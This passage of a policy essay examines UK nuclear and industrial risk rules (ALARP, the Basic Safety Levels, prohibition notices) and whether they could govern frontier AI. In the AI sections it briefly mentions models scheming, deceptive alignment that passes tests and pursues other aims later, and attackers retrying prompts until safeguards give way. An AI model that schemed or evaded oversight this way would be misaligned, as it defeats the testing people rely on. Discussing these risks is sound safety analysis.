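ONR's rules for plants that could close are harder to interpret. In its 2025 guidance on ageing plants, ONR says that if the risk is intolerable, it expects the owner to stop "unless there is no safer alternative". On that wording, the fuel plant has to stop, because closing it is a safer alternative.

The 2024 framework contains a similar rule, that no facility should operate above a Basic Safety Level unless there is no alternative. But ONR may still let a plant carry on if the owner shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and that there is a clear plan to reduce it within the shortest reasonably practicable period. The owner of the fuel plant has already shown that nothing more is practicable, so it would need only a plan.

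The scope of the 2024 exception depends on what counts as an "alternative". If closing the plant counts, the exception covers only cases like the waste store, where closing doesn't help. If ONR means only another way of running the plant, the exception covers every owner who has met the reasonably practicable duty and has a plan. ONR discusses the exception for ageing plants in general as well as for waste stores, which suggests that it sometimes intends the second meaning.

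Under the broader meaning, the limit depends largely on what is feasible. Whether the plant may run depends on whether the owner can reduce the risk at reasonable cost, which the duty already covers. The plan adds something to that duty, but its deadline also depends on what is practicable. If no practicable solution appeared for 30 years, the neighbours could face a risk above the limit for all that time.

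ONR could avoid this by requiring every such plan to include a date on which the plant will close if the risk is still above the limit. When an owner argues that an expensive upgrade isn't worthwhile because the plant will close soon, ONR already requires an irrevocable closing date, typically within ten years, and expects the risk to be below the Basic Safety Level in the meantime. It would make sense to treat plants above that level at least as strictly.

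A fixed limit can allow exceptions that depend on safety, such as when a crew is saving lives or removing waste, but it is undermined if an owner can get an exception because compliance costs too much. The same test applies to the NRC's proposal for a new process to extend an American radiation worker's dose limit for planned work, described in National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). If employers could get an extension just because a second trained worker was expensive, the limit would protect workers much less than it appears to.

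### New plants

ONR is stricter about new facilities. It generally expects them to meet the Basic Safety Levels as a minimum, and thinks that modern good practice should usually bring their risk down to the broadly acceptable region. It also expects a new reactor design to be at least as safe as comparable reactors operating or under construction anywhere in the world.

This is partly because safety measures cost less at the design stage, and partly because the main excuses for exceeding the limit rarely apply to a new plant. The site has no old waste to deal with, and no town depends on the plant yet for electricity or jobs. Not building the plant is also nearly always a safer option for the neighbours.

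One exception might be a new store that takes waste from an old one that is falling apart, because refusing permission would leave people in greater danger. The owner would have to show that the new store was part of making the old waste safer, and that no safer design could do the job in time.

This difference between new and old plants makes it important to apply the limit early. Once a plant is allowed to start, people may come to rely on it and closing it may become disruptive, which gives its owner reasons to argue for keeping it open.

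### Is closing the plant a "reasonably practicable measure"?

An owner can nearly always remove the risk from a plant by not running it. If that counted as a reasonably practicable measure, the duty might require a plant that was too dangerous to close, even without a separate risk limit.

Australian law requires businesses to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and to minimise any they can't reasonably eliminate. Safe Work Australia's *How to determine what is reasonably practicable* (2013), guidance from the national policy body for workplace safety, says that it may be reasonable to require a business to stop an activity altogether if a significant risk of serious injury or illness would remain after the business had considered all the "affordable" controls.

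British regulators have tended to treat closure as separate from other ways of reducing risk. The COMAH guidance told operators to list everything else they could do to reduce the risk. HSE expected only a minority to find nothing further to do "without shutting the plant down completely", which implies that closure was not on the list.

Counting closure as a measure would not help the ten neighbours much if regulators then applied the usual test to it. Closing the fuel plant would avert 10 × 5/10,000 × 20 = 0.1 deaths over 20 years, which is worth £200,000. With a factor of 10, the owner would have to close the plant only if closure cost less than £2 million. ONR lets duty-holders count lost profit as a cost of a measure, at least during a temporary shutdown. If owners could also count profit lost through permanent closure, any plant expected to make more than £2 million in profit over the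 20 years could stay open.

A profitable plant could then lawfully expose its neighbours to a risk for which a less profitable plant would have to close. Masur and Posner objected to the American affordability standard partly because it has a similar effect.

Safe Work Australia avoids this result by dropping the usual cost test at the last step. A business first compares the cost of each control with the risk. If a significant risk of death or serious injury remains, the business may have to stop, and the guide does not tell it to weigh lost profit against the danger. In effect, this adds a rough limit on residual risk to the reasonably practicable duty. The limit has no number, so it is unclear whether a 5 in 10,000 risk would exceed it. A business could also dispute it more easily than a published figure, particularly since the guide says only that stopping "may" be reasonable.

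### Stopping an owner who has broken no law

A regulator that wants to close the fuel plant can't rely on a breach of the duty, but it might be able to use a prohibition notice. Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act lets an inspector serve one on a person who controls an activity if the inspector believes that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector has to specify a breach of the law only if they think there is one. The activity then has to stop until somebody fixes the problem, and if nobody can, the notice can last indefinitely. The owner can appeal to an employment tribunal.

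Prohibition notices under section 22 fill most of the gap between the duty and the limit. Inspectors can use a limit that exists only as policy to help judge when a risk is serious enough for a notice, and the notice gives that judgement legal force. But section 22 contains no number either, so inspectors could use it against risks well below the limit and don't have to use it against every risk above. ONR includes prohibition notices among its powers, but promises only to consider closing a plant that exceeds a Basic Safety Level.

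ONR also has discretion over which licence conditions are necessary or desirable for safety, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, an article from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. ONR could presumably use that discretion to make a limit binding on a particular site. A new plant is simpler, because ONR can refuse the licence.

Outside the nuclear industry, HSE has been more hesitant to act on the risk of disasters than on risks to individuals. The COMAH guidance recorded a policy of not enforcing improvements where the only concern was that one accident might kill many people. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and could leave larger ones until they replaced the plant. So a site could have had an unusually high chance of a disaster without HSE using its powers, as long as no single neighbour's risk was too high.

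### The argument for closing the plant

The case against the fuel plant does not depend on its owner having done anything wrong. It can be set out as follows:

1. Above some level of risk, nobody may endanger another person for the sake of ordinary benefits such as profit or convenience.
2. The plant exposes its neighbours to a risk above that level.
3. Nothing the owner could do while running the plant would bring the risk below that level.
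4. Closing the plant would bring the risk below that level, and would not put anyone else in comparable danger.
5. The plant provides no benefit important enough to justify an exception.
6. So the owner must close the plant.

None of these steps depends on how hard the owner has tried. The owner's effort does affect whether they deserve punishment, and it helps to establish the third premise, because an owner who has looked carefully for ways to reduce the risk has better evidence that there are none.

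People who care only about total costs and benefits will reject the first premise, which is the fairness argument for limits. They would point out that the plant is expected to cause 0.1 deaths over 20 years and may earn millions. People who accept the first premise can still dispute the others.

The second premise is often the easiest to attack because it depends on an estimate of the risk. In *HID's approach*, HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The neighbours' true risk might be 5 in 1,000, which is fifty times the limit, but the owner will naturally emphasise the possibility that it is 5 in 100,000, which is below the limit.

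ONR expects owners to deal with uncertainty by using cautious assumptions and several independent lines of argument, and by doing research where that is reasonably practicable. But if analysts assume that every barrier will fail in a severe accident, an extra filter will look useless and the owner may leave it out. ONR therefore recommends realistic estimates in some cases, together with checks on whether a small change in the assumptions would make the accident much worse. If the estimate is still five times the limit, hoping the true figure is lower is a poor reason to keep running the plant.

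### Could we raise the limit instead?

If the plant is valuable but fails to meet the limit, the limit may be wrong. HSE says that what people tolerate can change over time and may differ between peace and war. Ministers have promised to clarify what counts as tolerable, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce asked. But Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found some of the promised clarifications on risk more than 90 days overdue at the end of September.

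It is acceptable to change a limit for reasons that apply to every plant, including plants that nobody is trying to save. For example, scientists might find that a given dose of radiation does less harm than they thought, or Parliament might decide after a public debate that people should accept more risk from industry in general.

It is different if ministers raise the limit to 5 in 10,000 because one plant can't get below that figure. The next plant might be at 8 in 10,000 and have an equally good case. A limit that rises whenever a valuable activity exceeds it depends on what is feasible, just as the duty does, and it no longer protects the neighbours when they need it.

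A good test is whether ministers would be willing to announce the new limit without mentioning the plant. HSE set the present limit with the hardest activities to control in mind, so the fact that a plant is unusually hard to control is a weak reason to allow it a higher one.

### What if closing the plant would cost lives?

Closing a plant can harm people too. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by heating and lighting homes and running life-support machines.

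This is a strong objection when the harm is a danger to particular people. Suppose the fuel plant also made a radioactive medicine that nobody else could supply. Without it, each of 200 patients would face an extra 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. Closing the plant would cause about two deaths a year among the patients and prevent 0.005 a year among the neighbours. It would also leave each patient with an extra risk a hundred times the limit. The fourth premise would then be false, and the plant should stay open for now.

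Even then, the owner would have to change how it operates. It could make only as much medicine as the patients needed and stop its other work, if that reduced the danger. The government could pay another manufacturer to start production. The exception should end when the patients have another supplier.

The objection is much weaker when the only harm is lost income, which nearly every owner could cite. Regulators should ask who would be in danger, how great the danger would be, and whether there is another way to prevent it. If customers would only pay a little more, the neighbours' claim is stronger.

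ONR can already take some of these harms into account. If closing one site would increase the risk at another, its inspectors may consider this when deciding what action to take, although it doesn't affect whether the owner has met the duty.

### Who decides that the country needs the plant?

The owner may say that the plant is essential to national defence or the electricity supply. ONR says it has neither the authority nor the knowledge to judge such claims, so at present they don't affect its decisions. But the framework allows an activity to continue for exceptional reasons, and national need is an obvious candidate. In wartime, a country might reasonably run a dangerous munitions plant that it would close in peacetime.

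An owner who cites the national interest to justify exceeding HSE's limit may be counting that interest twice. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", so it already allows for neighbours bearing a substantial risk for everyone else's benefit. To go above it, the owner needs a reason much stronger than the ordinary usefulness of electricity or fuel.

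The decision should also be made by someone other than the owner, who profits from the plant, and preferably not by the safety regulator either. If ministers think the country needs a plant whose risk is intolerable, they can say so publicly, explain why nothing safer would do, and set a date for reviewing the decision. They should also offer to rehouse the neighbours if that becomes possible. ONR could then report the risk honestly, without having to call it tolerable because the plant is important.

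The government's plan to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security would make this separation harder to maintain. Almost every large plant contributes to growth. If growth alone could justify an exception, the owners of the largest and most profitable plants would find it easiest to get one.

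## Whether the reasonably practicable test can work for AI

Some AI laws already tie the required level of safety to what is feasible or reasonable. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by use and which include software for screening job applicants. If risks remain after the Act's other requirements are met, providers will have to eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and add controls for those they can't eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be acceptable.

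"Technically feasible" is closest in meaning to "technically available", and it leaves out cost. Read literally, it would require a provider to adopt every design improvement engineers know how to make, however small the benefit. The draft Act was stricter still, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called that test unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly, and considered reasonableness as one principle for deciding how much risk management is enough.

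They seem right about the draft. A provider could make almost any AI system slightly safer with another month of testing, so a duty to do everything possible would never end. The final wording only partly solves this, because another month of testing is also technically feasible. Providers and regulators will probably consider cost when they decide which risks are "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes something similar, linking acceptable residual risk under the Act to ALARP, precaution and proportionality.

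Like the UK framework, Article 9 combines a duty to reduce risk with a condition on the risk that remains, so it could in principle block a system even if nobody can make it safer. But it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge whether a system meets the condition.

New York came close to adopting a broader rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred large developers from deploying a model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

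A court could have read "unreasonable" in two ways. It might have called a risk unreasonable only if the developer had left out a precaution that was worth the money and effort, so the developer's duty would have depended on which precautions were feasible. Or it might have weighed the danger of releasing the model against the benefits, in which case a developer with no precautions left to add might still have had to withhold its model. The second reading fits the words better, because the clause prohibited deployment and not just careless deployment.

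The courts will not decide this, because the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when she signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. According to its opening findings, safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the findings don't create a duty to take that care. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices". If a developer breaks its own framework,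 the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the Act does not penalise a developer for setting itself weak rules, as long as the framework covers the required subjects.

Even the definition of catastrophic risk gives developers some discretion, since it covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thinks these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. California's similar law also relies on disclosure and does not restrict deployment, according to Cooley.

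### An AI model that suits the test

The reasonably practicable test can work well for narrow AI. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied the idea to a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The team, which includes HSE staff, defined the risk of using the model as the expected cost of acting on its answers. For a weld whose true condition is s:

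risk(s) = sum, over all possible answers, of (cost of acting on the answer × probability of that answer given s)

The team estimated the probabilities from 246 test images. The model passed 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound. The team estimated that a missed crack costs about £49,000 on average, so missing 2 in 64 adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each cracked weld. The team assumed that a human inspector, who costs £350 per image, never makes a mistake.

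The inspector is therefore better value for cracked welds, but the model is much cheaper for sound ones, and it passed 72 of the 77. The best policy depends on how common defects are. If cracks were the only defect and more than 87.2% of welds were sound, the best policy was to have the model check every image and send the inspector only the defects that looked serious.

The team chose the policy with the lowest expected cost, without the bias towards safety that British law requires. A duty-holder could easily add that bias with a disproportion factor, because the team could count the model's errors, put a price on a failed weld, and compare the model with the inspector who does the job now.

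### The case for using the test on frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety researchers at the University of York, want frontier AI developers to adopt the methods of safety engineers, including ALARP. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power, but the researchers think both have left out much of what made it useful.

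Most safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engineers would not accept that argument on its own. They consider an engine safe because of careful decisions made throughout its design, and they treat tests as only part of the evidence.

Feakins and colleagues describe steps for AI developers to follow. The developer lists the hazards, eliminates those it can, and reduces the others by changing the design or limiting the possible damage. It then records the residual risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

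The reasonably practicable test could be applied, for example, to a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model learned the relevant facts in training, and the developer can't remove them all because the training data is too large. So the developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Under the test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer can stop adding safeguards once the money, time and effort needed would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

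Under this approach, developers would have to consider precautions before training a model, when some are easiest to take. The requirements would also get stricter as techniques improved, whereas a detailed rulebook might soon be out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended safety cases partly because developers can choose the methods that best suit each system. But most of these benefits come from looking for hazards early and writing down the reasoning, which developers could also do under a fixed limit.

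It is also unclear who should accept the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues first say that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much of it to tolerate, and later that the risk owner decides. If the developer is the risk owner, it would be accepting a risk of death mostly on behalf of strangers.

### What the test assumes

A reasonably practicable duty gives clear answers when certain things are true:

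- The duty-holder knows of some safety measures and can roughly estimate their effects.
- There is settled good practice.
- One duty-holder controls the risk and the means of reducing it.
- The hazard does not adapt to the measures taken against it.
- The possible harm is limited in size.

All of these are roughly true of the weld classifier, but frontier AI falls short on each.

#### Measures with known effects

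Developers know of some safety measures and can partly measure their effects. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model is scheming if it secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

This is a large improvement, but the legal test requires an estimate of how much less likely serious harm has become. If a model has 10,000 opportunities to cause a disaster and a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If training makes the model ten times less likely to take each opportunity, the chance of disaster is still about 63%. With only ten opportunities, the same training would cut the chance from about 1% to 0.1%. A developer that knows only how often its model misbehaves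 in tests can't tell which case is closer to its own.

Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in safety engineering will work for frontier AI. Regulators can still rank safety measures by type without numbers, as ONR does for nuclear safety. ONR prefers avoiding a hazard to containing it, and automatic protection to protection that somebody has to switch on. In a similar ranking for AI, keeping dangerous material out of the training data would come above teaching the model to refuse, and watching for misuse would come last. A developer could use this ranking to choose where to begin, but not to judge whether it has done enough.

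#### Settled good practice

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. Most standards for AI risk management were written for narrow systems, and the safety practices now emerging for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. Carmakers can use safety levels from an international standard, ISO 26262, whereas frontier developers set their own. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought the methods for frontier safety cases were too new for anyone to establish best practice, and the two 2026 papers suggest this hasn't changed much.

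Without established good practice to follow, developers would have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it from first principles. To do that, they need estimates of what each precaution would achieve, which frontier developers mostly lack. They therefore largely lack both of the usual ways to show that they have done enough.

#### One duty-holder in control

ONR's rule is that only factors within the duty-holder's control count. A clear benefit of applying this rule to AI is that a developer could not excuse a hasty release by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise release first.

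But the same rule would leave out precautions that work only if everyone takes them. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally able to help a terrorist design a virus. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so the withdrawal achieves almost nothing and the duty probably doesn't require it. The same is true of each company, so all five can meet the duty while still offering their models, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

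A developer doesn't fully control its model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it, and how it interacts with other software. They call the methods for predicting misuse immature.

#### A hazard that does not adapt

ONR keeps its risk framework out of security decisions because the threat from intelligent adversaries doesn't lend itself to numerical estimates, and much of the danger from AI also comes from such adversaries. Unlike a crack in a weld, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can adapt to the safeguards, trying one prompt after another until the model complies. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts today may block far fewer once people share the prompts that work.

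The model might adapt too. Feakins and colleagues' example hazards include deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while its developer tests it and pursues other aims later. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that a safeguard will work after release.

The possibility of an adversary doesn't rule out a duty to take reasonable precautions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation still regulates nuclear security, and many AI failures, such as bad medical advice, involve no adversary. But an adversary makes gross disproportion much harder to judge, because the value of a safeguard depends on how the adversary responds.

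### When the harm could be extinction

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP helps with assessing the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of such a catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". If a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, an assessor who multiplied the two would find an infinite risk and could never approve the model. They think ALARP eases the problem because the risk owner can decide that further reduction would be grossly disproportionate and deploy the model anyway.

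This doesn't work if the severity really is infinite. The test compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit:

benefit = reduction in probability × severity

If extinction is treated as infinitely severe, any measure that makes it less likely has infinite benefit. No finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that, so the developer would have to adopt every such measure. It also could not rank the measures by benefit, because one that halved the chance of extinction and one that barely reduced it would both have infinite benefit. If a measure made one route to extinction less likely and another more likely, the developer would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

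A risk owner could still use judgement to decide when to stop adding safety measures, which may be what the York researchers have in mind. ONR accepts that a duty-holder doesn't always need a numerical argument. But by stopping, the risk owner would be deciding that the remaining chance of extinction is small enough to accept. The reasonably practicable test can't support that decision, because it only determines whether the next measure is worth its cost.

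It makes more sense to treat extinction as an enormous but finite harm, the death of about 8 billion people. For a measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, at £2 million for each death averted and a disproportion factor of 10:

- expected deaths averted = 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000
- benefit = 8,000 × £2 million = £16 billion
- the most the developer must spend = 10 × £16 billion = £160 billion

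The sum uses the value of preventing a fatality as intended, for a small change in each person's risk. Each of 8 billion people has their risk of death cut by one in a million, which is worth £2 to each of them. One could object that £2 million is a British figure and that people in poorer countries would pay less, but at a tenth of the value, the developer would still have to spend up to £16 billion. Counting the future generations who would otherwise never be born would raise the figure.

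How much a developer must spend depends heavily on how many people a disaster would kill. The table shows, on the same assumptions, the smallest reduction in the probability of disaster that would require a developer to buy a £10 million safeguard.

| Deaths in the disaster | Reduction in probability that makes a £10 million safeguard compulsory |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
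| 8 billion | 1 in 16 billion |

The test is manageable for the accident in the first row, which is roughly the smallest that New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers. Experts could sensibly discuss whether a safeguard reduces the chance of such an accident by 1 in 100, but nobody can tell whether one reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 16 billion. The burden of proof is on the duty-holder, so the developer would have to show that the safeguard reduces the chance by less than that, which it couldn't do. It also couldn't defend itself by saying that it can't afford the safeguard.

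Taken literally, then, the test would require developers to take almost every precaution that might plausibly reduce the chance of extinction, and to abandon a model if they couldn't afford them all.

A developer might reply that precautions can cause deaths as well as cost money. If a model would help scientists find a treatment that saves 10,000 people a month, delaying it by a month to avert 8,000 expected deaths would do more harm than good. This is a legitimate argument, because HSE requires duty-holders to subtract any risk that a safety measure creates from its benefit. But the developer would need evidence for the figure of 10,000, which is likely to be about as uncertain as the chance of extinction.

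### Why the same test could be lax

Regulators are unlikely to make developers spend £160 billion based on such a calculation. Most British duty-holders follow good practice instead of making such calculations. If AI regulators likewise accepted whatever developers usually do, the required spending could fall from £160 billion to zero.

Competition makes this a serious possibility. Suppose two developers are competing for the same customers, and a safeguard would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million but delay each new model by six months. If both adopt the safeguard, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one does, it will. Each may therefore leave the safeguard out, even if both would prefer that both used it. The safeguard then never becomes normal practice, and each developer can point to the other as evidence that it isn't normally required.

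The reference in New York's law to "industry consensus best practices" has a similar weakness. A precaution becomes part of an industry consensus only when the more reluctant developers accept it, and they have the most reason to resist expensive precautions.

Even when they compete, developers have commercial reasons to maintain safety standards. Customers want reliable products, and a disaster at one company could damage the whole industry. According to the New York State Senate's bill, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers will probably need little pressure to adopt precautions that are cheap or that improve the product. They have much less reason to adopt an expensive precaution that mainly protects strangers from an unlikely catastrophe, although weighing cost against risk requires the most spending in that case.

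### Could regulators define good practice instead?

In Britain the regulators, not the industry, decide what counts as good practice. ONR, the nuclear regulator, accepts some standards that duty-holders wrote themselves, but it looks for evidence that they are still relevant and considers whether companies adopted them for safety reasons. It also looks at what other hazardous industries do.

If an AI regulator declared the six-month safeguard good practice, both developers would have to adopt it or do something equally effective, and neither would lose customers to the other. This answers the objection about competition, at least for developers under the same regulator.

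The regulator would need a legal duty on which to base its standards. A British code of practice gets its force from the duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, including rules about further reporting, but the Act contains no general duty of care for those rules to spell out. New York would first need something like the "unreasonable risk" clause that it deleted.

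The regulator would also need to know a lot about AI. ONR can draw on safety standards that countries developed through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and on more specific ones that European nuclear regulators agreed. An AI regulator would start with much less and would have to learn largely from the companies it was regulating. It could sensibly begin with precautions that few people dispute, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, having outsiders test them, and preparing for incidents. From January 2027, New York will make large developers describe what they do about all three.

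Developers in other countries would be harder to regulate. European nuclear regulators have shown that countries can agree on common standards, but a government that hopes to lead in AI may be reluctant to require a six-month delay if other governments don't.

Finally, a regulator can only require precautions that somebody has invented. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If that is still true when such systems arrive, every developer could meet the duty by using the best precautions available, and their models could still be extremely dangerous.

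## Whether a fixed limit can work for AI

A fixed limit on danger could stop a developer even if it had already taken every practicable precaution. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed limits that would cap the probability of a disaster or rule out particular outcomes, particular uses, or a whole class of AI system.

### Limits on probability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. American aviation regulators, for instance, say that a failure that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer could promise that its model would add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people.

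Koessler and colleagues think such a risk threshold should inform a company's decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to justify an automatic stop. A company that exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or its regulator, or run more tests. This is weaker than a fixed limit, because the company could still go ahead.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers set a "risk tolerance", a level of risk they promise not to exceed, and eventually express it as probability multiplied by severity. Under the framework, regulators should in principle choose this level through a democratic process. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several categories of expected harm, with the safeguards and responses for each fixed in advance.

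If risk is measured by multiplying probability by severity, a limit of one expected death a year treats the certain death of one person the same as a 1 in 8 billion chance that everyone dies. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths would reject that. The alternative is to set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, which Koessler and colleagues found is much more common among regulators.

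Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a limit on the risk of human extinction from AI of around 1 in 100 million a year.

### Limits on outcomes and uses

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, start from outcomes. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. The risks they list range from chemical and biological weapons to discrimination and toxic content. For weapons, they would set the threshold at the point where a model helps an attacker substantially more than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals do.

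These limits are less absolute than they sound. The duty is to make "reasonable efforts", which is close to the language of the reasonably practicable test. Raman and colleagues also say that crossing some of the thresholds should lead to more risk management, not an immediate halt. That seems right for much of their list, because the fairness argument for limits is about death and serious injury. It gives far less support to an absolute limit on toxic language.

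Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to predict, purely from a person's profile or personality, that they will commit a crime, or to build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Except for medical or safety reasons, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, even if the alternatives cost more. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, adds bans from December on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) interpret the Act as legal acceptance that some AI applications must be ruled out, not just made safer.

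Officials can enforce Article 5 without estimating a probability, because they mostly need to know what a system does and what its owner uses it for. The article resembles HSE's bans on lead glazes and 2-naphthylamine, which also covered things society could easily do without. But it bans uses and does not limit what a model can do. A company would not breach Article 5 just by training a model able to design a lethal virus.

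The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Its suggested bans included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting a system copy itself without permission. An inspector could check compliance with the first, because a government decides whether to hand over its launch codes. But a developer can only make it unlikely that its model will copy itself, so somebody has to decide how unlikely is enough. A red line on a model's behaviour therefore still needs a numerical limit, or at least a standard of proof.

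In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement sets no numerical limit on risk, but scientists could not agree that a system was safe without some idea of how much risk "safe" allows. They might disagree, for example, about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is acceptable.

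### How unlikely would extinction have to be?

HSE's limit of tolerability for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If an AI accident would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. So the limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 1% over a century.

HSE also has a criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Read literally, this is no help. Extinction also kills 50 or more people, so the criterion would allow it a chance of 1 in 5,000, which is looser than the individual limit. To get a stricter figure, we have to assume that the permitted chance falls as the number of deaths rises. The simplest assumption is inverse proportion:

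permitted yearly chance = 1/5,000 × (50 ÷ number of deaths)

For 8 billion deaths, this gives about 1 in 800 billion.

| Rule | Permitted chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Russell's figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| HSE's disaster criterion, extended in inverse proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

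The last figure goes well beyond what HSE claims. HSE proposed a single point, based on Canvey Island, and warned that it might not suit even a burst dam. The formula extrapolates from that point to a disaster 160 million times larger. British practice does not follow the formula even for much smaller disasters. At 1,000 deaths the formula gives 1 in 100,000, but according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. Regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people thus differ by a factor of 100,000, so we can't expect their rules to provide a clear limit for one that kills 8 billion.

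The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 80 million because they rest on different ideas of what makes extinction bad. The individual limit applies to each person separately, and by that measure it is no worse for someone to die with everyone else than to die alone. Inverse proportion counts the deaths, but not the people who would never be born or the loss of anyone who could rebuild. Existing safety rules assume there will be survivors, so a limit on extinction risk can't be derived from a rule about chemical plants. It requires a new decision about how much humanity should risk.

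Disagreement about which row of the table is right matters less if the risk is high. Suppose a careful assessor thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next 30 years. That is about 1 in 285 a year, 35 times the loosest figure in the table, so people who favored different rows could still agree that the risk was too great.

Everyone alive is exposed to the risk from every AI developer, whereas few people live beside several chemical plants. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the total risk would be about 1 in 500 a year. A regulator would therefore have to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. American launch regulators faced a smaller version of this problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch, and replaced these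 limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

### Why nobody can check these figures yet

The simplest way to show that an accident is rare is to observe a long period without one. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an accident is below 1 in 10,000, you need about 30,000 years without one. For 1 in 800 billion, you need 2.4 trillion years.

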